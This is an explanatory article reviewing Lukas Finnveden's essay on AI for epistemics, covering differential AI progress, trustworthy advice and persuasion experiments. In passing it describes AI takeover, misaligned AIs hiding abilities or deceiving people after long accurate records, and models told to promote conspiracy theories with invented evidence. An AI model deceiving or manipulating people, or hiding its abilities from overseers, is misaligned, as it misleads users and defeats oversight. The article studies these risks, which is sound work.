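# Lukas Finnveden's essay "What's Important in 'AI for Epistemics'?"

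## The essay and the case for acting early

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* is an August 2024 essay by the researcher Lukas Finnveden on how advanced AI could improve or damage the way a society works out what is true. It is available on the website of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. "Epistemics" means the ways people and institutions form beliefs, and how reliably those ways lead to the truth. A society's epistemics include peer review, intelligence analysis, newspapers and the habit of asking a chatbot.

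The essay looks ahead to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Finnveden takes this to be roughly AI that could do almost all economically relevant work, and he focuses mainly on the possibility that it arrives within ten years. He wants AI's ability to understand and predict to develop ahead of its more dangerous abilities, and he wants people to have good reason to trust what AI tells them, both before the largest decisions about AI come up. AI itself may soon be better at this work, so doing it now needs some justification.

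### How the essay came about

Finnveden has a computer science degree from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. According to Forethought's profile, he was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. On LessWrong, he lists his current job as research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

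The idea is older than the essay. In November 2023 Finnveden published *Memo on some neglected topics*, written for a meeting about community building in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The memo covered problems other than alignment, the task of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. It suggested speeding up the use of AI for finding the truth relative to its use for propaganda. In January 2024 Finnveden published a series of five posts, an introduction and four lists of projects. The third post was *Project ideas: Epistemics*. "Few of the ideas in these posts are original to me", he wrote in the introduction. In both the January list and the August essay he credits many of the ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how advanced AI could play out.

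Others proposed similar ideas that year. In May 2024 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pitched the idea to entrepreneurs in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*. He had no worked-out plan and called the post "more an invitation to explore the space", but he wanted a founding team that knew forecasting, AI, product development and an initial group of users. He also warned founders against building anything that the next generation of models would make obsolete. In July 80,000 Hours released an interview in which Shulman gave his own version of the case to the host, Rob Wiblin. Finnveden's essay came out the following month.

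### Unforced errors

Finnveden's argument from importance starts with his expectation that AI will automate both finding and spreading knowledge, including good and bad persuasion. He expects AI to do more than replace human analysts one for one. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so anyone could delegate an investigation that today only a ministry or a bank can afford. If developers learn to train AI that reliably seeks the truth, people who delegate to it will also have less reason to fear deception. And because researchers can control what an AI has seen, they can test methods of reasoning on questions whose answers it does not know, which is very hard to do with people.

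Finnveden's January list also includes ways AI could make people's beliefs less accurate. AI may become far better than any human at persuasion, in which case people's beliefs would depend more on what the AI's controllers want and less on the facts. People may ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they now find repugnant, some of which may be correct, and so never change their minds. AI could also gradually weaken the pressure to hold accurate beliefs. Until now, people and groups have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, but once AI makes all the decisions that matter for someone's power, that person can believe anything without losing power. Finnveden is unsure how much this pressure has mattered in history, but he cannot rule out that it mattered a good deal.

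So AI will change what people believe, for better or worse. How much is at stake in that? Finnveden's answer is that most of the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from humans, comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone powerful wants a takeover. If one happens, the likeliest reason is that people who could have prevented it underestimated the danger. He says much the same of human extinction: nearly all powerful people oppose it, and he strongly suspects that they could stop the exceptions from bringing it about. If he thought people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about takeover risk, Finnveden writes, his own probability of takeover "would more than halve". (Beliefs are well calibrated when the things a person calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.)

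Finnveden gives no starting figure for this estimate, so this example uses an invented one. Someone who agrees with him and puts the chance of takeover at 20% would drop below 10% on learning that everyone who matters will judge the risk sensibly, a reduction of more than ten percentage points. No real project could achieve all of that. One that raised the chance of sensible judgement by five percentage points would cut the risk by about half a point (0.05 × 10), which is much less than his estimate suggests but still a great deal for one project.

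Giving better forecasts to the leaders we actually have, with everything else unchanged, would probably reduce the risk by less than half. Finnveden's halving is how much his probability would fall if he learned that people would have good beliefs. A world in which presidents and chief executives judge AI risk well is likely to have steadier governments and better-run companies too, and some of the lower risk would come from those.

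In a footnote, Finnveden also names races between states as an exception. A state may see the danger clearly and race anyway if it thinks the gap between winning and losing to a rival is about as large as the gap between losing and a takeover. As an invented example, let winning be worth 1, losing 0 and takeover −1. Suppose racing brings a 20% chance of takeover and otherwise an even chance of winning, while not racing means losing with no risk of takeover. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is more than 0, so a perfectly calibrated state races. If takeover is instead worth −10, racing is worth 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, and the state doesn't race.

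Finnveden expects that a government that saw a significant risk would halt the race between its own companies. He is "decently optimistic" that a race between countries would stop if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. The calculations above suggest that this also depends on how bad each state thinks it would be to lose, and good advice would have to be right about how bad losing would be as well.

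In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives the example of COVID-19, which he estimates did more than $10 trillion of damage. He argues that trustworthy AI advisers would have shown governments years earlier that prevention was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. He thinks they would also have urged American leaders to override the Centers for Disease Control when it blocked other laboratories' tests while its own test failed, and to put far more money into vaccines before the trials finished.

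Ignorance explains only part of this example. The local officials in Wuhan who may have played down the first cases had reason to fear for their careers. Shulman thinks advice helps here too if it is public and credible, because officials who follow it can cite it to defend their decisions, while those who ignore it look much worse afterwards.

Wiblin raised three objections with Shulman. Some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that no AI can run. People distrust good sources today and could distrust an AI with an excellent record. Politics is also about power, so the Democrats running against Donald Trump in 2020 might well have asked their AI advisers how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman replied to the first objection that some people already forecast social questions better than others, so progress is possible. The objection about power seems harder to answer, but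 it weakens the COVID example more than it weakens Finnveden's argument. A party can gain from its opponent's loss in an election, but almost no one would gain from an AI takeover, so self-interest would mostly lead well-informed people to try to prevent one.

Finnveden gives one more reason to value good epistemics, which does not depend on the risk of catastrophe. AI could help people reason about ethics by showing what a moral principle would lead to in practice, predicting which ways of deliberating go badly wrong, or tracing a moral disagreement to a disagreement about facts.

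### Why not leave it to later AI

In the January list, Finnveden says one of the best arguments against working on such questions now is that AI may soon be much better than people at answering them, so it may be sensible to wait and ask it. He replies that nobody knows whether AI will become good at analysing these problems before or after it gains the abilities that cause them. If the dangerous abilities come first, people will for a time have to make the largest decisions without the help they were counting on.

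Finnveden suspects that the order will be the bad one. In a footnote to the version of the list on his blog, he explains that present methods of training AI work best where feedback is plentiful, and that "creating scary technologies" probably offers better feedback than working out policies to handle them. For example, a test can show whether a new molecule binds to its target, but it may take a decade to find out whether a treaty was wise. In *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Finnveden and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the related point that even when AI does the research and development, it may be hard to make a tool excellent if nobody can assess its quality.

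Suppose, to invent some dates, that AI can design a dangerous pathogen in January 2030 and can give sound, trusted advice on biosecurity policy that October. Work today that brings the advice forward by nine months would close the gap. If the advice were going to arrive in 2029 anyway, the same work would not have this benefit. The argument therefore applies only to decisions that fall inside the gap, and it is weaker if the gap is short. The gap could be short because an AI able to do original biology may well be a good policy analyst too. Whether anyone can speed up one ability without the other is a large, separate question.

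A short gap may still do a lot of damage if events move quickly. Shulman expects the pace of change to rise steeply once AI automates AI research, and he thinks the difference between two months and two years could be enormous for some AI safety tasks. Finnveden wrote in his 2023 memo that some things take time however good the advice is. For example, he thought the world's nations might be unable to agree on a form of global governance in under a month. In the memo, he judged the case for waiting "pretty good" but not overwhelming.

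Good advice also has no effect until people believe it. Shulman imagines a government asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and getting an answer that favours OpenAI. The answer might be right, but the government would have no way to tell. Working out how to test and verify such advice also takes time, as does persuading officials to use it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly recommends starting now to build and test tools for epistemics, deal-making and decision advice, so that they are in wide use by the time AI is rapidly improving AI.

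Finnveden admits that it is awkward to consult AI about the danger of AI when people cannot be sure the AI is on their side. He thinks the advice could still be useful. Developers might have aligned their current systems but worry about the next, more capable ones. Or they might trust an AI on questions where they can check its reasoning piece by piece, while still fearing that it could turn on them without warning.

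### Whether early choices last

The timing argument is about getting through a dangerous few years. Finnveden adds a claim of path dependence, which is that what happens in those years could settle how well society reasons long afterwards, so that acting late could not undo it. He finds this claim weaker, seeing "decent plausibility arguments" for it, compared with "very solid grounds" for the importance of AI's effect on epistemics.

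Finnveden starts by noting that society already reasons worse than its technology allows, because political and self-serving motives distort beliefs, and that those motives will not vanish when AI arrives. This is a fair reason to doubt that better tools will fix everything on their own, but it does not show that early choices matter, since a distortion that persists whatever anyone does gives no reason to act soon.

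Feedback is the more interesting mechanism. Finnveden thinks people often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but those with poor judgement cannot tell which methods are good, so their judgement stays poor. Unclear evidence also lets people keep comfortable beliefs while thinking of themselves as truth-seekers. Good judgement reinforces itself in the same way. He thinks poor judgement is hardest to escape in ethics and other parts of philosophy, where there are few objective standards to correct people.

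Such a loop produces path dependence only if it is strong enough. In a toy model, a society's judgement is scored from 0 to 1, and each year's score is half of last year's plus 0.4. Judgement reinforces itself in this model, yet a society that starts at 0.2 rises to 0.5, then 0.65, and ends up near 0.8, as does one that starts at 0.9. A stronger loop could create a threshold, with judgement declining in societies below it and improving in those above it, so that the starting point matters permanently. Finnveden thinks this is possible, writing that a bad enough landscape "might not be self-correcting", but he offers no evidence on how strong the loop is.

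Finnveden's most original argument is that the time to win agreement on an AI-based method is before it produces results. He calls this a "veil of ignorance" argument, a term from political philosophy. Nobody yet knows which side such methods will favour on many controversies. People generally expect a sound method to support what they already believe, so they may agree now to give it weight. Once it has contradicted them, they have a motive to find fault with it. Finnveden hopes that people who have publicly said they trust a method will find it harder to back out.

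Finnveden notes one exception: people who already dislike an older method's answers will be suspicious of a new method that resembles it. This exception may be large, because chatbots have been answering contested political questions for years and plenty of people have already decided which way the chatbots lean. People can also easily agree to a method behind the veil and easily withdraw that agreement later. The argument seems strongest for new methods applied to questions that have not yet split along party lines, which may still include some questions about AI policy.

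Trust takes years to earn, so an institution that people will rely on in a crisis needs to start building its track record well before the crisis. Finnveden thinks the first to fill a niche may get a "semi-permanent advantage" over later rivals. This seems right as a description of how trust works, but an early provider whose advice is bad would get the same advantage.

The argument about early investment is the weakest. Finnveden can imagine AI companies working steadily to make their systems strong forecasters and strategic analysts and sharing those abilities with other institutions. He can also imagine them using AI almost entirely for technical research. Since both futures seem possible, he suggests, which one happens may depend on what people do now. He concedes that being able to imagine both "might just be a fact of my own ignorance", and this seriously weakens the argument, because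 a person who cannot predict an outcome will be able to imagine several, even when nobody can influence it. He also concedes in a footnote that once general capabilities are high enough, he expects it to be easy to apply them to epistemic work, barring problems with alignment, so neglect would cause a delay but no permanent loss. A delay at the wrong moment could be very harmful, but that is the timing argument again and doesn't support path dependence.

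Even if the pace of AI progress were fixed, who had access to the tools, and when, could determine whether an important decision was made with AI advice. Finnveden would like access to be wide and early, with dangerous knowledge such as instructions for making weapons removed where necessary. If the tools are very powerful, he thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check the others. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of feedback, since a government that could reason better than its opposition for even a year might use that time to secure a lasting advantage.

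### First reception

The essay received little attention. By spring 2025 it had 66 points and one comment on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, and 48 points and no comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. A piece on AI-enabled coups that Finnveden wrote with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar got 128 points and 18 comments on LessWrong within weeks of being posted that April.

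In the only EA Forum comment, a reader asked why this work should rank above building tests for deceptive AI or for AI's hacking ability. Finnveden doesn't make that comparison in the essay. He had come closest in the 2023 memo, where he rated the risk of human deliberation going wrong on the importance, neglectedness and tractability criteria that effective altruists use. He found it easy to defend the claim that 10% of the value of the future was at stake, and he guessed that people in the movement had spent fewer than ten working years on the problem. On tractability, or how much progress more effort would bring, he wrote "Very unclear!"

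The reader's alternatives also overlap with Finnveden's programme more than the question implies. The unforced-errors argument supports giving powerful people accurate beliefs about takeover risk, and a test that catches an AI deceiving its developers is one way to do that. Someone convinced by the argument could therefore reasonably build deception tests.

Readers of Todd's post complained about funding. In 2025, the charitable funding platform Manifund and Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, held a one-day event for building prototypes, which Finnveden attended. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* reports that about 40 people took part, the judges looked at nine projects, and three winners split $10,000. One team used language models to look for errors in published papers serious enough to warrant retraction, and tested its tool on 100 papers. Another wrote a browser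 extension that generates forecasting questions from the news page a reader is viewing. A third entry consisted only of instructions to make GPT-4.5 argue back.

One of the opening speakers asked how to tell whether a tool improves anyone's thinking or is merely fun to play with, a difficulty that applied to all nine. Afterwards some attendees discussed how to build up the field, and considered residencies, fellowships and retreats for existing teams. Manifold's notes of those conversations include the remark that hackathons of this kind "don't necessarily have great track records" of getting new projects shipped.

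## Improving AI's understanding ahead of its other abilities

AI may develop dangerous abilities before it can give good advice, and Finnveden looks for ways to change that order. He calls this differential advancement, which means speeding up one kind of AI ability relative to others. This requires deciding which abilities to compare, and he offers three comparisons.

### Three comparisons

Finnveden compares how good AI is at persuading people of true things with how good it is at persuading people of anything. He wants what he calls asymmetric persuasion, where AI is better at persuading people of true claims than false ones. An AI that could win any argument from either side would do badly on this measure, even if it usually chose to argue for the truth.

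Finnveden also contrasts understanding with building. Understanding covers forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building covers coding, robotics, and research and development in AI and biology. He suspects, but is not confident, that it would be good for understanding to improve ahead of building. New technologies could cause accidents, and the one that worries him most is AI takeover. They could also give the wrong people the means to make bioweapons. Better understanding could reduce both risks.

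The remaining comparison is between the abilities developers can get from an AI, which Finnveden calls aligned capabilities, and those the AI could use for its own ends. If the AI can use much more than developers can, it could surprise them with powers they lack. Even without a takeover, people could then get an AI's full ability only for goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, and easier to confirm that a technology works than that releasing it will cause no catastrophe. Poor aligned capabilities would therefore tend to make the other two comparisons less favorable.

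Why think that understanding and building can advance separately? Finnveden gives four differences:

- Building usually gets better feedback from experiments.
- Building lends itself more to precise mathematical models.
- Technical problems are more specialised, while understanding often means combining messy information from several fields.
- Understanding is more often political, so whoever does it has to correct for bias.

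He grants that all four have exceptions. He ranks feedback and mathematical precision first because they determine how people can work. An engineer with a quick test can try plausible ideas until one succeeds, or train a neural network that nobody understands and see whether it performs. A mathematician can usually check a theory more easily than find it. Someone advising on a treaty can do neither, and must rely on imprecise reasoning and on intuition formed from a few cases. That reasoning has to be good enough to trust without a test to reveal mistakes.

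Finnveden's categories don't correspond exactly to how quickly feedback arrives. Forecasting counts as understanding, but a forecast of next week's news can be scored next week. Choosing the direction of an AI research programme counts as building, though it may be years before anyone knows whether the choice was right.

### Getting at what an AI knows

Finnveden uses the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market to show how an AI's knowledge can remain hidden from its developer. The AI might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but the developer would see only projected prices. If it expected an airline's shares to fall because it had inferred that a war was coming, for example, the developer would see the lower price but not the reason for it.

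Three related fields of research could help. One is scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people, usually with help from AI, judge work they could not judge alone. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each AI will expose the other's mistakes.

Weak-to-strong generalization, a framing from OpenAI, deals with supervisors who know less than the AI they supervise. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including its errors, and study when the strong model learns the task instead of copying the errors. Eliciting latent knowledge, a framing from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when no available feedback directly rewards honesty.

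All of this work would increase aligned capabilities, since developers could use more of an AI's knowledge for goals they choose. Finnveden also expects it to improve AI's understanding more than its ability to build things, because it helps most where feedback is poor, and an engineer who can run a test needs the AI's reasons less.

Each method would support asymmetric persuasion. With scalable oversight, people who distrust an AI's bare assertions could still accept a claim if it came with a step-by-step argument and they had checked some of the steps. Weak-to-strong research could give them scientific grounds for trusting answers they cannot check. Eliciting latent knowledge would directly reveal what the AI actually believes.

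Developers can also train AI on tasks that depend on understanding. They can score its forecasts, or have policy analysts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) rate its work. Such training clearly favours understanding over building, but its effect on aligned capabilities is less clear. Models already pick up some understanding of politics and strategy from the text they learn from, and further training partly adds to it and partly makes it usable. Finnveden expects the unusable part to shrink somewhat overall, though he is not fully confident. For persuasion, the training helps only if developers look for methods that lead to the truth and don't simply reward whatever convinces people.

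### Experiments on people

Finding such methods requires experiments on people. Finnveden recommends Tom Davidson's proposal to optimise AIs to manipulate people, see which techniques they use and learn to detect them. Experimenters could take questions with known answers, have an AI argue for the true answer with some people and a false one with others, and note which kinds of argument are equally persuasive for true and false answers. Another AI could then learn to flag those arguments. In the January list on Forethought's site, Finnveden hopes that its warnings would help with questions that have no agreed answers, such as ethical questions.

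Experiments on people using AI are more urgent than experiments on AI alone. Researchers can test an AI at any time by asking it to forecast past events it has not seen, a method called past-casting. This doesn't work with people, because they already know what happened. To learn whether an AI's arguments improve people's forecasts a year ahead, researchers have to collect the forecasts and wait a year.

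Finnveden adds that results may differ between technical questions, such as whether some code has a backdoor, and political questions, such as what would follow from an American deal with China on transformative AI. He thinks the political questions matter more here.

### Whether the truth persuades better

Finnveden had some encouraging evidence when he wrote the essay. In the "web of lies" test, part of a Google DeepMind evaluation, models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. He wondered whether this was just because training for honesty had made them poor liars, but Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the company, told him that, as far as he knew, getting the model to lie had been no trouble.

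Larger experiments have since had less reassuring results. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with an AI that the researchers had told to either promote or debunk it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how many points belief moved, on average, towards the AI's side.

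| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

With standard GPT-4o, the difference between promoting and debunking was not statistically significant. Debunking did produce more very large changes. When the researchers used the model without safeguards, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, against 7% for promotion. But people rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger, at 4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale. A company that trained its model on ratings like these could easily make it less truthful.

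Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments worked much better than relying on the audience. The instruction cut the effect of promotion by roughly two thirds but left debunking about as strong, so debunking moved people roughly 2.4 times as far as promotion did. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was told to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often ended up arguing against the theory.

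GPT-5.2 went further without any such instruction, even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in those theories fell by 14 points on average. So asymmetric persuasion is achievable, but it seems to depend more on what developers build than on people's ability to spot a lie.

People may not be able to judge an AI's argument by checking its steps. Promotion worked even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, raising belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three GPT-4o experiments. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context. Someone who checked such an argument might find every step true and still accept a false conclusion.

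In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing context. Costello and colleagues did something similar when they corrected the people they had misled. In the first experiment, another copy of the AI rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. This result is encouraging for debate, but only to a limited extent, because the researchers also told participants that the first AI had deceived them, which a judge in a real debate isn't told.

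The experiment with the four newer models also included mock social media posts. Debunking cut the share of people who would publicly post in favour of their theory by 23.9 percentage points, while promotion raised it by at most 8.8 points with any model. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe. If that holds outside the experiment, false beliefs would spread less than the table suggests.

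In the conspiracy experiments, researchers explicitly told AI to mislead. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that accuracy can suffer even when AI is told only to persuade. They had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. Because the positions were political opinions, the experiment cannot compare true conclusions with false ones, but the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made in these conversations.

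The most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to persuade. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the same instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% under other instructions to 62%. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and used it to choose open models' replies. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Finnveden warned about this kind of indiscriminate training for persuasion.

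The inaccurate claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. If errors are only a by-product of making more claims, developers could remove them without making true claims much less convincing. This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that debunking worked about as well when they told the model to be accurate.

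### Good research as good epistemics

Even if developers can favour truth in persuasion, an AI's understanding may be too closely linked to its ability to build things for anyone to improve one without the other. A reader of Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt's 2026 follow-up objected that doing good research is largely a matter of good epistemics. A researcher has to judge what the problem is, what others already know and what follows from it. An AI that got better at this would be better at analysing policy and also at designing the next AI. The reader doubted, though, that the link is one to one.

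A partial link would weaken the plan but not necessarily defeat it. In the earlier example, sound biosecurity advice comes nine months after dangerous pathogen design. If a project brings the advice forward by six months and the pathogen design forward by two, the gap shrinks to five months. But everyone also has two months less to prepare, and whether the project is worthwhile depends on what they could have done in that time.

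Finnveden's 2024 writing predates this exchange but contains several possible replies. He prefers drawing out abilities a model already has over adding new ones. He reasons that a misaligned AI could probably use its hidden abilities in a takeover attempt anyway. Drawing them out shows people what the AI can do and lets them use those abilities to supervise AI.

In a made-up example, a model has 100 units of ability and its developers can use 60 of them, which leaves a gap of 40. Work that adds 5 units and lets developers use 15 more narrows the gap to 30. If the same work added 20 units instead of 5, the gap would widen to 45.

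This reply addresses the concern about AI takeover better than the concern about faster AI progress. If a company learned how to get its model's honest opinion on which experiments to run, it would probably use that opinion to build the next model sooner.

Finnveden also advises choosing neglected work over work that others will do better. For example, AI companies already have huge incentives to build agents that can work for longer, so a small epistemics project would add little there. He is especially wary of advancing pre-training with synthetic data, which means using AI-written text in the main stage of a model's training. He thinks this could be so useful for AI in general that advancing it might do net harm by leaving less time to prepare for transformative AI.

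Choosing neglected work seems sensible, but if the work succeeds, others could take it up. If someone found a reliable way to grade strategic advice, companies selling AI to executives would want it too, and they could use it to train AI for many other purposes.

### Cheap feedback and hard questions

Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk who describes himself as self-taught in AI and philosophy, has warned for years that AI's other abilities could outpace its understanding. His reason, which resembles Finnveden's, is that philosophy and long-term strategy offer neither huge amounts of data nor fast, cheap feedback to train on. He therefore expects AI to speed up mathematics, coding, technology and the manipulation of people much more than philosophy or strategy. He thinks AI could even set philosophy back if it gets better at producing convincing arguments than sound ones.

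In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares AI doing philosophy to image generators drawing hands. The generators once made impressive landscapes but drew hands with four or six fingers. Their training pictures showed few hands clearly, but anyone could recognise a bad hand, and developers could photograph more hands if they needed to. Dai later noted that generated hands had become much better. Good philosophical data is also scarce, but nobody can quickly produce more of it, and it is hard to tell whether an AI's philosophy is improving.

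AI's record in 2026 supports Dai's view in fields where feedback is easy to get. In *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* (2026), an unnamed blogger attributes recent gains in mathematics and code to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The resulting models have made new mathematical discoveries and can hack into companies.

The blogger suspects that the same training damages open-ended thinking, partly because a grader that gives no credit for "I don't know" trains a model to guess. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. But those are older models, and getting facts about people wrong is different from reasoning badly about ethics. A better test would compare versions of one model saved before and after each kind of training, and the blogger doesn't know of anyone who has run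 it.

The evidence on philosophy itself is mostly impressions. The philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), rates current models' answers below those of PhD students but above those of most undergraduates. The philosopher Dan Kaufman writes in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (Leiter Reports, 2026) that some academic philosophers actively use AI in their research. This suggests that they find it useful but does not show that it improves their conclusions.

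A present weakness won't necessarily last, either. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) points out that AI has gained new skills rapidly in recent years and, on the simplest extrapolation, will gain more.

Dai himself has suggested that AI could instead speed up philosophy and strategy more than science and technology, which may have to wait for experimental results when philosophy and strategy seemingly would not. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument. But the argument works only if AI can tell good philosophy from bad, since otherwise AI would just produce mistakes faster.

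Dai seems right that AI has advanced most where feedback is easy to get. It is much less clear whether AI is failing to improve at philosophy and strategy, and the lack of feedback that makes training hard in those fields also makes progress hard to measure.

Dai would like to pause AI development now, partly to work on this problem. He also shares Finnveden's interest in better strategic advice from AI. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, he suggests that strategically competent AIs might recognise that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. He warns that this could backfire if those AIs are misaligned.

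Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that correctly answer important moral questions. One plan is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and for the best AIs to grade the next generation. This works only if people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The participants who gave higher marks to arguments for conspiracy theories are a reason to doubt this, though they were not trained philosophers.

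Bentham's Bulldog prefers a plan from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask those AIs about philosophy. Finnveden's January list includes the same idea of finding methods that work where the truth is known and applying them where it isn't. The plan could fail if ethics depends on starting with the right intuitions. An AI that started with the wrong ones could reason very well and still be wrong, and developers would not see the problem in its mathematics or forecasting scores.

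## Making AI advice trustworthy and checkable

Finnveden also wants people to trust AI as much as it deserves and no more, since they gain little from good AI reasoning if they ignore it and can be harmed by believing bad reasoning. In the August essay on Forethought's site, he says this half of the work is no less important than improving AI's abilities, and that he wrote less about it only because of how the essay came about.

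### Producing knowledge and passing it on

Finnveden distinguishes between AI producing knowledge, by doing original research that Wikipedia would not accept, and AI communicating knowledge, by talking with people and answering their questions. One chatbot can do both in a single conversation. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes language models as systems that can pursue knowledge on their own and shape what everyone else knows. When the same system does the research and reports it, no editor or reviewer checks for mistakes before the reader sees them.

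When AI produces knowledge, Finnveden wants openness about how it reached its results and as little formal or informal censorship of those results as possible. He also wants as many people as possible to have a technically skilled institution they trust to check the methods, though Republicans and Democrats, for example, could trust different ones. Institutions with different political affiliations could all inspect one central project, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge.

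Agreement between rival AIs is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two AIs each answer yes-or-no questions wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 6% of the time. If they learned the same errors from the same internet text, they always agree and are still wrong 20% of the time. Rival institutions would need to use different data and training methods, not just put different people in charge.

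Finnveden wants companies to publish the rules that govern what their AIs say to people. Some already do, in documents called constitutions or model specs. These describe what a company wants its AI to do, but the AI may not have learned to do it, so he also wants independent evaluators to publish reports on how truthful each AI is.

### How an outsider could check an adviser

The January list, also on Forethought's site, has several ideas for how people outside an AI company could tell whether to trust its model. One is for the model to give a long justification with every answer. If the justification is solid enough, it matters less why the model wrote it. Ideally, a reader could check each step separately, and the conclusion would follow if every step held, though Finnveden suspects this may be infeasible.

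Spot checks are more likely to find an error when errors are common. If an argument has 200 steps and 20 are bad, someone who checks 20 at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one bad step. If only one step is bad, the chance is 10%. Spot checks are therefore good at catching sloppy work but will usually miss a single well-placed lie. They also miss what an argument leaves out, as the conspiracy experiments showed.

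A company could instead describe how it trained the model, so that outsiders could look for sources of bias. If training mainly teaches a model to imitate data, the company should ideally release that data, but it is valuable and there is far too much of it to check easily. Finnveden thinks constitutional AI helps, because the company trains the model on feedback guided by a short written list of principles, which it can publish without giving away the data. The company could also describe how it collected and filtered text from the internet. An honest description would reveal a deliberate slant but could miss one that the model picked up by accident.

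The description also has to be true. Finnveden suggests outside auditors and good whistleblower policies. For the highest stakes, such as dealings between rival states, he suggests technical ways to verify how a company used its computing power. Auditors can see trade secrets without publishing them, but everyone else has to trust the auditors. Whistleblowers can expose a lie only if insiders know about it.

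An organisation that can develop AI can also repeat the key experiments, or even whole training runs. This is the most direct way to confirm that a training method produces the behaviour its developer describes. However, few organisations could afford to do this for a leading model, and a faithful repetition would reproduce any bias built into the method. Finnveden suggests working out what government auditors, opposition parties and allied countries would need in order to verify the most important claims, and urging them to acquire it.

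Most people won't do any of this because they lack the technical background or the time. They have to rely on endorsements from people they trust or on the AI's track record. A track record is easy to understand, and hard to fake if someone else keeps it. But it covers only questions whose answers are already known, and a misaligned AI could be accurate for years and then deceive people when the stakes are high.

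Finnveden thinks that by far the best way to test one of these proposed checks is for a company to adopt it and see whether outsiders come to trust it, and whether it would really stop the company from misleading them. The second condition is essential because a useless audit could still win outsiders' trust.

Surveys would be quicker. Finnveden would present scenarios to government officials, AI researchers, and ordinary Democrats and Republicans, and ask what would make them trust the AI in each. People might need something nobody has thought of, or they might already trust AI too much, in which case the job would be to give them reasons for doubt. He warns that people are bad at predicting their reactions to hypothetical events, especially when those reactions depend on what everyone else thinks.

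### Testing for truthfulness

Finnveden wants independent evaluators to report what share of an AI's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, how often it contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, and how it performs on lie-detection tests. Evaluators could also have people discuss a topic with the AI and then answer questions about related matters. If the conversation makes people's answers worse, the AI may be misleading them even if nobody can find a false sentence.

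He also proposes asking pairs of questions that differ only in which side the answer embarrasses. According to a footnote to the January list, the AI should be as likely to give a straight answer when the evidence is inconvenient for one side as when it is inconvenient for the other.

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator writes 200 pairs of questions about American governors. In each pair, one question has a well-documented answer that embarrasses a Republican, and the other has an equally well-documented answer that embarrasses a Democrat. Graders mark each of the AI's replies as direct or evasive, with these results.

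| Replies to the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Straight on both | 130 |
| Straight only when the answer embarrasses the Republican | 50 |
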